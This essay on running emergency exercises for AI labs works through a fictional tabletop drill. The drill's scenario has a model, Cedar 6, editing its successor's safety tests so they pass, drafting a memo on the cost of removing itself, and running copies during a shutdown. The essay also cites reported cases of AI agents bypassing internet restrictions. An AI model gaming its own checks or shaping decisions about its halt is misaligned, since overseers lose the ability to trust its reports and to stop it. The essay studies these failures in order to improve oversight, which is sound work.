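It is hard to show that the system saves lives, because no American plant has had an accident since 1979 that tested the public evacuation plans. Staff may also get better at exercises without improving as much at handling real emergencies. But the system clearly keeps serious findings from being forgotten. A missing fleet of buses near a reactor would have been a graded fault with a deadline, and a regulator would have asked about it after four months.

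### Who should run it, who should see it and who has to act

A lab's own staff can supply the facts for an exercise, but someone who does not report to the players should choose the scenario, control the rival and write the findings. This could be one of the outside auditors promised under the White House accord or a government evaluator. If it is a government evaluator and officials are among the players, the government's side would need a second evaluator. Any outsider should disclose what else they sell to the lab. In 2004, America's nuclear industry hired a security company to play the attackers in mock raids on plants, many of which the same company guarded. Even an honest team would have struggled to convince anyone that it had tried its hardest against its own colleagues.

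The strongest objection to letting labs run their own exercises is that they would be marking their own work. They could choose an easy scenario, describe a failure as a "learning opportunity" and tell the board that everything went well. Labs have three reasonable arguments for keeping the details secret all the same:

- **Security.** A report that explains how to delay a shutdown, or names the only two people who can order one, would be useful to a thief or a hostile state.
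- **Legal exposure.** A written finding that leaders knew about a dangerous fault could appear in a later lawsuit. Lawyers may respond by restricting the report to a handful of people, or by advising the company not to write one.
- **Candour.** A chief executive who expects to read the transcript in a newspaper will act for the newspaper.

The security argument is the best of these, but it only justifies withholding details. The NRC keeps the weaknesses found in its mock raids confidential and reports overall results to Congress and the public. The legal argument is weaker, since a company that finds a fault and fixes it quickly has a good defence, and the evidence is most damaging when the company did nothing. Legislators could also protect exercise reports from use in lawsuits if the lab meets its deadlines. American aviation offers a precedent for protecting candour. Pilots report their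 own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations reported promptly.

Secrecy also did real damage in the cases above. The councils that had to cope with a pandemic did not see the lessons of Cygnus. The Treasury and the Bank of England were still withholding details of their 2004 exercise when Cohen and Giles asked for them in 2009, long after the information could have caused a run on either bank. Nobody outside the authorities could have asked in 2006 why the law was still missing. The fairest arrangement is probably to give different readers different versions:

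| Reader | What they should receive |
|---|---|
| Staff who have to fix a fault | Everything about that fault, including what the players did |
| Independent directors, trustees, the outside evaluator and a cleared government official | The full report, with no cuts by management |
| The public | The date, the players' positions, who wrote the scenario, the number of findings at each grade and how many are overdue |

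Outsiders would still have to trust the evaluator about what each grade means, as they have to trust METR about Anthropic's redacted evidence. But a journalist or a senator can use a sentence like "two Level 1 findings, one of them 60 days overdue", and a thief would learn almost nothing from it.

Each finding then needs one person with the authority and money to correct it. In 2004 three authorities shared responsibility for the finding, and every level of government shared responsibility for the Pam finding about buses. For each of its findings, a lab should name one executive to make the correction, set a date, and name someone outside that executive's department to confirm it. Some faults will be the responsibility of the board or a government, which makes a shared exercise awkward because nobody has authority over all three groups. Each group would have to agree in advance to accept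 its own list of findings.

Missing the deadline must also have a consequence. No regulator can shut down a lab over a failed exercise, but the lab's board could set a similar rule. It could refuse to renew the time-limited authorisation for AI-led research suggested earlier while any Level 1 finding was overdue. Even a minor finding, such as a faulty telephone list, could then delay a billion-dollar project, so the chief executive would have good reason to get it fixed.

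Northern Rock and COVID-19 both followed long quiet periods, which suggests using such periods to do some of the work that nobody has time for in a crisis. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry describes "hibernated" studies, research plans that scientists write in advance and start when a new disease appears. Britain committed only about £3.8 million to nine of them between 2009 and January 2020. A lab could similarly prepare a set of safety experiments to run during a pause, with the computing power already costed, and use an exercise to test whether anyone can start them within a day.

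### Where the comparison fails

All of these fields had real events to learn from. Planners in New Orleans had decades of hurricanes to study and could estimate how many people owned no car. If 100,000 people have no transport and a bus carries 50, evacuating them takes 2,000 busloads, and an evaluator can check that calculation. Nobody can calculate the equivalent number for an intelligence explosion. Evaluators of an AI exercise can grade plain failures, such as a board that cannot reach a quorum, with some confidence, but they should be much less confident when grading a decision to continue or stop. Penalties based on those grades might push labs towards whatever the evaluator believes.

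Unlike a hurricane, a capable AI system with access to a lab's files could read the after-action report and learn which alarms nobody answers. This strengthens the security argument for secrecy, and means keeping the full report from the lab's own models as well as from spies.

Pandemics and bank runs also grow quickly, but a pandemic's doubling time is fairly steady. If infections double every three days, they increase about a thousandfold in a month and need another month for the next thousandfold increase. In the fast scenario, the doubling time keeps shrinking, so fixed intervals that suit a nuclear plant would fail. An exercise every two years could miss the whole explosion, and if an evaluator made a Level 1 finding in month eight, the 120 days would end in month twelve, when the explosion was over.

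One way around this is to measure deadlines by research progress instead of calendar time. A lab might have to fix a serious fault before its research advances as much as it used to in two months. That would allow 30 days when research runs at twice its old speed and about a week at eight times. Some repairs take more than a week, and the lab would then have to slow its research until they were complete.

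## An exercise worked through from the first warning to the report

In this exercise, a lab's executives, its directors and a group of officials spend a morning working through an accelerating crisis. The companies, events and numbers are fictional, though several injects copy things that happened in 2026. A lab called Cedar uses its newest model, Cedar 6, to do most of the research on the next one, Cedar 7. Cedar's closest rival is another lab, Birch.

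### Three rooms and two clocks

The chief executive, the heads of research, safety and infrastructure, and the general counsel sit in the first room. Four outside directors sit in the second. The chief executive, who is also a director, has to leave the first room to attend a board meeting. Five officials sit in the third, including one from the government's AI testing team. The control team plays everybody else, and two of its members play only Birch. Each room also has an observer.

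The rooms can use only the channels they would really have:

| From | To | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | Board | The chief executive's reports, and a letter from the head of safety if the lab's real rules allow one |
| Executives | Government | One telephone number and an incident form |
| Board | Government | Nothing arranged. Directors can ring the outside auditor or find an official's number themselves |
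| Any room | Birch, foreign states, the press | A telephone that the control team answers |

News can also arrive by accident. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that officials heard about the weakness in Anthropic's Fable 5 because Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call about something else.

The calendar follows the fast scenario, so the four turns stand for six months, three months, six and a half weeks, and 23 days. Each turn opens on a single day, which the players in each room play in real time. When the turn ends, the control team moves the calendar to the next opening day, and whatever the players ordered has been running in the meantime. If players put off a decision until the next opening day, in any turn, about as much research happens in between as used to take a year.

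Before play, the control team writes down what is really happening in the scenario and seals the note. The speed-up is real. Cedar 6 is adjusting the safety tests until its successors pass, not to escape but because it has learned that its work gets used when they do.

### The plan the players start with

A lab should use its own emergency plan in the exercise, if it has one. Few such plans are public. Anthropic once promised to write procedures for pausing training and to run exercises on them, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave this commitment half marks because it was for future work and had little detail. In Future of Life Institute's *Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025), which compares eight developers, only Z.ai reported a written emergency plan with a trigger, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster. It also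 reported a live drill within the past year. Z.ai reported this in a survey and has not published the plan.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when losing control of an AI should set off an emergency response. OpenAI has since adopted one for its own research. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed an important security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, they should pause the work.

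One more general plan, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), divides the response into containment, which cuts the system off from the computers, networks and power it needs, and neutralisation, which ensures it cannot come back when people restore them. Containment takes two forms. Circuit breakers, used for accidents, trip automatically and reset quickly, like a trading halt on a stock exchange. In escalation, used when a system resists, people authorise each step and keep it in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone. The severity classes run from 0, for incidents a lab can handle within one data centre, to 2, for those that require shutting down power or other critical infrastructure over a wide area.

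Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework and argues that the response should work even when both are poor. That seems optimistic, because a group has to know whether a model is resisting before it can choose between a circuit breaker and escalation, and Cedar's executives will not know this.

The most concrete pause procedure is in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. It is meant for a government project, but a company could use most of it. Cedar's plan borrows from all of these and fits on a page:

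1. Any member of the technical staff can stop a training run by ringing the duty officer. The duty officer carries out the stop and has no other contact with the model, so that it cannot talk them out of it.
2. If nobody can show within 30 minutes that a safety alert is false, the work it concerns stops.
3. Whoever asked for the stop explains it in writing within an hour. Only the board can extend a stop beyond three days.
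4. If two measurements that share no data both put research at twice its old pace or more, Cedar 6 stops working on Cedar 7 within 72 hours, until the head of safety has reported to the board. Only the board can waive this rule.
5. Whatever has stopped stays stopped until somebody outside the research team has checked it.

The fourth rule is invented for this exercise. The time limits are guesses too, apart from the 30 minutes and the hour.

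### Turn 1: two speeds (9:00 to 9:45)

| Time | Recipient | Inject |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Executives | Cedar's capability index shows progress at 2.1 times its old rate |
| 9:05 | Head of safety | An outside evaluator, using different data, estimates 1.4 times, with a plausible range of 0.9 to 2.3 |
| 9:10 | Board | The quarterly papers, written before either figure, say that productivity is "improving steadily" |
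| 9:20 | Government | The evaluator writes that Cedar's last public report does not adequately support its claim of low risk |

The letter to the government copies a real one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reached that conclusion about Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

By 9:45 the executives have to decide whether rule 4 applies and whether to pay for another measurement. The directors have to decide whether the quarterly papers are enough, and the officials have to decide whether to ring Cedar.

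A group might mistakenly average the two figures, get 1.75, and move on because this is below 2. Rule 4 does not use averages, and the evaluator's range includes 2. A good group says that, strictly, the rule does not apply yet, then asks the evaluator for a larger set of tests that allows for any change in the number of chips, since a big delivery could have raised the index by itself. If the executives order these tests, they get the results at the start of the second turn. Otherwise nobody sees the results until the third turn, and the control team does not tell the executives about this delay.

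### Turn 2: the successor's safety tests (9:55 to 10:40)

| Time | Recipient | Inject |
|---|---|---|
| 9:55 | Executives | The evaluator's larger set of tests, if they ordered it, gives 2.2 times |
| 10:00 | Head of safety | Cedar 7 passed 37 of its 40 safety tests. A tester has repeated them on an isolated machine without Cedar 6's help, and Cedar 7 passed 29. Cedar 6 had edited the test software before the first run |
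| 10:10 | Head of research | A memo puts the cost of taking Cedar 6 off the project at eight weeks. A footnote on the last page says that Cedar 6 drafted it |
| 10:15 | Government | The head of a cloud company, on a call about electricity prices, mentions that Cedar's model has been "marking its own homework" |
| 10:25 | Board | If no executive has told the directors about the repeated tests, the auditor rings the chair to ask what they make of them |

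Under the second rule, the executives have until 10:30 to either show that the alert is false or stop Cedar 6's work on Cedar 7. By 10:40, the board must decide whether the stop should last longer than three days, and the officials must decide whether a remark made by phone justifies a call to Cedar.

Each of Cedar 6's edits looks reasonable, so reading them one at a time will not show whether they are acceptable together. OpenAI found that a model working for long periods could take a series of acceptable steps that added up to something nobody would have approved, and it paused internal use of the model while it rebuilt the safeguards.

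The players also have to rate how serious this is. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a five-level warning scale. Level 2 covers isolated incidents, or several research findings that point to the same problem, and Level 4 includes evidence of strategic concealment. The eight missing passes could fit either level, depending on why Cedar 6 made the edits. At 10:20, the observers ask each room to write down a level before hearing what the others think. If the executives write 2 and the officials write 4, they will probably disagree about everything else until somebody explains why their ratings differ.

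Executives often think they can only leave a model running or switch it off. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) suggest looking separately at where a system is working, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. Within minutes, Cedar could take away the model's permission to change test software and lose almost nothing by doing so. That is a good first step, but it does not satisfy rule 2.

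Cedar 6 helped to build Cedar 7, so whatever is wrong may already be in the successor. Executives who treat the problem as just a software fault miss this. They remove the permission, ask Cedar 6 to repair the tests, see 40 passes and have everyone back at work by lunch. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before neutralising the threat puts everybody back where they started. A better group keeps Cedar 7 out of use, has people rebuild the tests with an older model, and probably includes someone who has read the memo's last page.

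### Turn 3: a rival's announcement and a leak (10:50 to 11:35)

| Time | Recipient | Inject |
|---|---|---|
| 10:50 | All rooms | Birch announces that its models will plan and run its next round of research, with people reviewing the results |
| 10:55 | Executives | A reporter has both sets of test results and will publish them at 11:15 |
| 11:00 | Board | Cedar's largest shareholder asks the chair to confirm that no pause is planned |
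| 11:05 | Executives | The evaluator's figure of 2.2 arrives, if they never ordered it |
| 11:15 | All rooms | The story appears |
| 11:20 | Government | Beijing asks whether an American lab has lost control of a model, and wants an answer by 11:35 |

The executives have twenty minutes to tell the government before it reads about the incident in the news. The general counsel may object that no law requires a report. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) lists the deadlines that a lawyer would check. California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Union's code of practice allows two days after serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five after a serious cybersecurity breach. Nobody at Cedar is hurt and nothing has broken down, so the general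 counsel could well be right, but it would be a mistake to conclude that Cedar should keep quiet. If the general counsel is worried about liability, the executives can point out that the European code says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

Beijing's question is realistic. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September to share information about AI dangers. The agreement gives the officials a reason to answer, but they may find that nobody has decided who should. They do well if they call Cedar first, then tell Beijing what they know and when they will call again.

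Birch's announcement puts the most pressure on the executives. If Cedar 6 is still off the project, they will want it back. Somebody will argue that the rule was written for a world where nobody else was this close. That might be a good argument, but only the board can accept it, and the board has to put its reasons in writing. If the executives put Cedar 6 back to work without the board's agreement, they have overridden the trigger.

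They could ring Birch instead. The two people playing Birch have sealed instructions to accept any pause and keep to it if an outside evaluator can check it, but to break it secretly if nobody can. Anthropic has suggested that a crisis line for AI might link two companies, though its agenda does not describe how one would work.

### Turn 4: the halt (11:45 to 13:15)

| Time | Recipient | Inject |
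|---|---|---|
| 11:45 | Government | The president's office wants all work on Cedar 7 stopped by 13:15. It leaves the wording and the legal basis to the officials. Their file includes a note in which the government's own testers cleared Cedar 6 for release |
| 12:10 | Executives | The head of infrastructure is stuck in a lift and cannot be reached until 12:40 |
| 12:15 | Executives | If the officials have not called, the control team passes on the demand without any explanation |
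| Order + 10 minutes | Executives | The dashboard shows the training run as stopped |
| Order + 25 minutes | Auditor | The cloud provider's log shows 30% of the chips, at a second site, still working on Cedar 7 |
| 12:50 | Head of safety | Researchers ask to keep 200 copies of Cedar 6 running to "monitor the shutdown" |
| 13:00 | Board | The chief executive asks for permission to restart in 48 hours |

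This turn has a 90-minute deadline, like the one Anthropic received in June, and the testers' note comes from the same episode. Demir (2026), in *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models*, cites a source who said that Anthropic had completed testing with the government and had its approval to release Fable. The officials should ask their own testers what has changed before they call Cedar. The lift is based on a similar example that a consultant who runs exercises for energy companies gave Hurley.

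The officials first have to say what they want stopped. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* quotes the company on a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller ones continued. This can be sensible, but an official who heard only "pause" might have assumed the computers were idle. A usable order to Cedar specifies the runs and sites it covers and any work that may continue.

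Somebody then has to carry it out. In OpenAI's September incident, staff expected the affected run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and they were unsure whether it should have. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. OpenAI says it can now stop a model within 35 seconds, so the technical process of stopping a run need not account for much of such a delay. By this turn Cedar's research is running at 16 times its old pace, so a delay of two and a half hours allows as much research as 40 hours did before.

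Gruetzemacher recommends that circuit breakers fail safe, so that a broken one disconnects the system instead of leaving it running. Cedar could apply this to people by requiring fresh approval every hour for each large run. With the head of infrastructure in a lift and no deputy to approve it, the run would stop by itself.

The most likely mistake is to trust the dashboard. The executives tell the officials that everything has stopped, the officials tell the president's office, and nobody calls the auditor, who knows that not everything has. A good group asks the auditor to read the provider's log before it reports anything. It declines to use the 200 copies of Cedar 6 to monitor the shutdown and finds another way to do it. Its board replies to the chief executive with a list of conditions for a restart and does not promise a date.

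### The scoring sheet

The observers fill in one sheet for each run. Before play starts, they have the standards and a sealed list of who holds which decision rights.

| Line | What observers record | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Time from each warning to an order that says who does what | 30 minutes, with nothing left for the next turn |
| Authority | Who gave the order | The person on the sealed list, or a named deputy |
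| Information | Which of twelve chosen facts, three per turn, reached the next room before it decided | At least nine |
| Trigger | Whether players followed the plan's rules, waived them or argued them away | Followed, or waived by the board in writing |
| Verification | Who confirmed that the work had stopped, and from what record | Someone outside management, from a record that Cedar's staff cannot edit |
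| Doubt | Whether anyone asked for evidence that might show the alarm to be false, and what they did with it | Asked before ordering anything longer than three days, and acted on the answer |

For the information line, the facts that went missing are more useful than the count, because a company can see what to change from "The board never learned that Cedar 6 wrote the memo" but not from "eight out of twelve."

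### Scoring a false alarm

On another morning, Cedar's deputies play a scenario with the same first turn but a different sealed note. This time, a large delivery of chips caused a one-time rise in the index. Cedar 6's edits fixed real bugs in the test software, and the isolated machine had a version without the fixes. The evaluator's larger set of tests gives a result of 1.1, so rule 4 never applies. Anyone who asks to have the safety tests repeated again on matching software gets 37 passes two days later.

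Two invented groups both stop work on Cedar 7 in the second turn. They are right to stop, because nobody can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

| Line | Group that stops everything | Group that checks |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Pass (6 minutes) | Pass (24 minutes) |
| Authority | Pass | Pass |
| Information | Fail (5 of 12) | Pass (10 of 12) |
| Trigger | Fail. Claimed that rule 4 applied, on one measurement | Pass. Found that rule 4 did not apply |
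| Verification | Pass. The auditor read the log | Fail. Relied on the dashboard |
| Doubt | Fail. Never asked for another repeat | Pass. Asked, and restarted when it came |

The first group halts all of Cedar's research, which is still halted when the third turn opens three months later. The second group stops only the work on Cedar 7, leaves written instructions to restart if the new results match the original ones, and loses two days. The first group would have won if the sheet had only the speed, authority and verification lines. A group that never stops anything fails the trigger line in both scenarios because it ignores rule 2.

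A needless three-month halt also makes the next alarm harder to act on, because Cedar's directors would remember the lost quarter. Stix and colleagues worry about "crying wolf", where people apply the term "loss of control" to events that fall short of it and others stop taking the term seriously.

Organisers should not add up the lines into a total score. The second group did better overall, but it could not prove that its model had stopped, and that might be the only line that matters if the scenario really happened.

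### One finding from the report

Suppose that in the first run the executives did believe the dashboard. A weak after-action report would say that Cedar should "improve communication around halts", and nobody could ever show that it had or hadn't. A useful entry looks more like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | At 12:32 the executives told the government that all work on Cedar 7 had stopped. At 12:47 the provider's log showed 30% of the chips still working on it |
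| Cause | The halt procedure stops the largest job at the main site. No one has written one for the second site |
| Grade | Level 1, because Cedar could not be sure of stopping its own model |
| Owner | The head of infrastructure, who may take engineers off other projects to fix it |
| Deadline | 30 days, after which the board's authorisation for AI-led research lapses |
| Who confirms | The outside auditor |
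| Retest | Two unannounced drills at least a week apart, one of them at night. Both have to pass |

### A fifteen-minute drill

The retest uses real computers and involves no discussion. Cedar sets up a small, harmless training run across two test clusters, one at each site, so that a mistake would do almost no damage.

1. At 3:10 on a Sunday morning, the auditor rings an engineer on the night shift and says, "This is a drill. Please stop test run 14."
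2. The engineer rings the duty officer, who should answer within three minutes.
3. The duty officer stops every job on the run's list, at both sites, by 3:20.
4. By 3:25 the auditor has checked the provider's log, using a login that Cedar does not control, and found no chips working on the run.
5. The engineer writes a short explanation by 4:10. Somebody else approves the restart.

In the second drill, the auditor arranges for the duty officer not to answer, and the engineer has to find the deputy.

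Fifteen minutes is not an especially hard target. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* describes a system the US government set up in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, the system cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. The State Department still holds exercises in which staff try to deliver such a message in under ten minutes.

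Cedar's engineer will probably be slower than the computers, because many people in that position would first ring their manager to ask whether they are really allowed to stop a run. The clock keeps running during that call, and the auditor should find out afterwards what the manager said.
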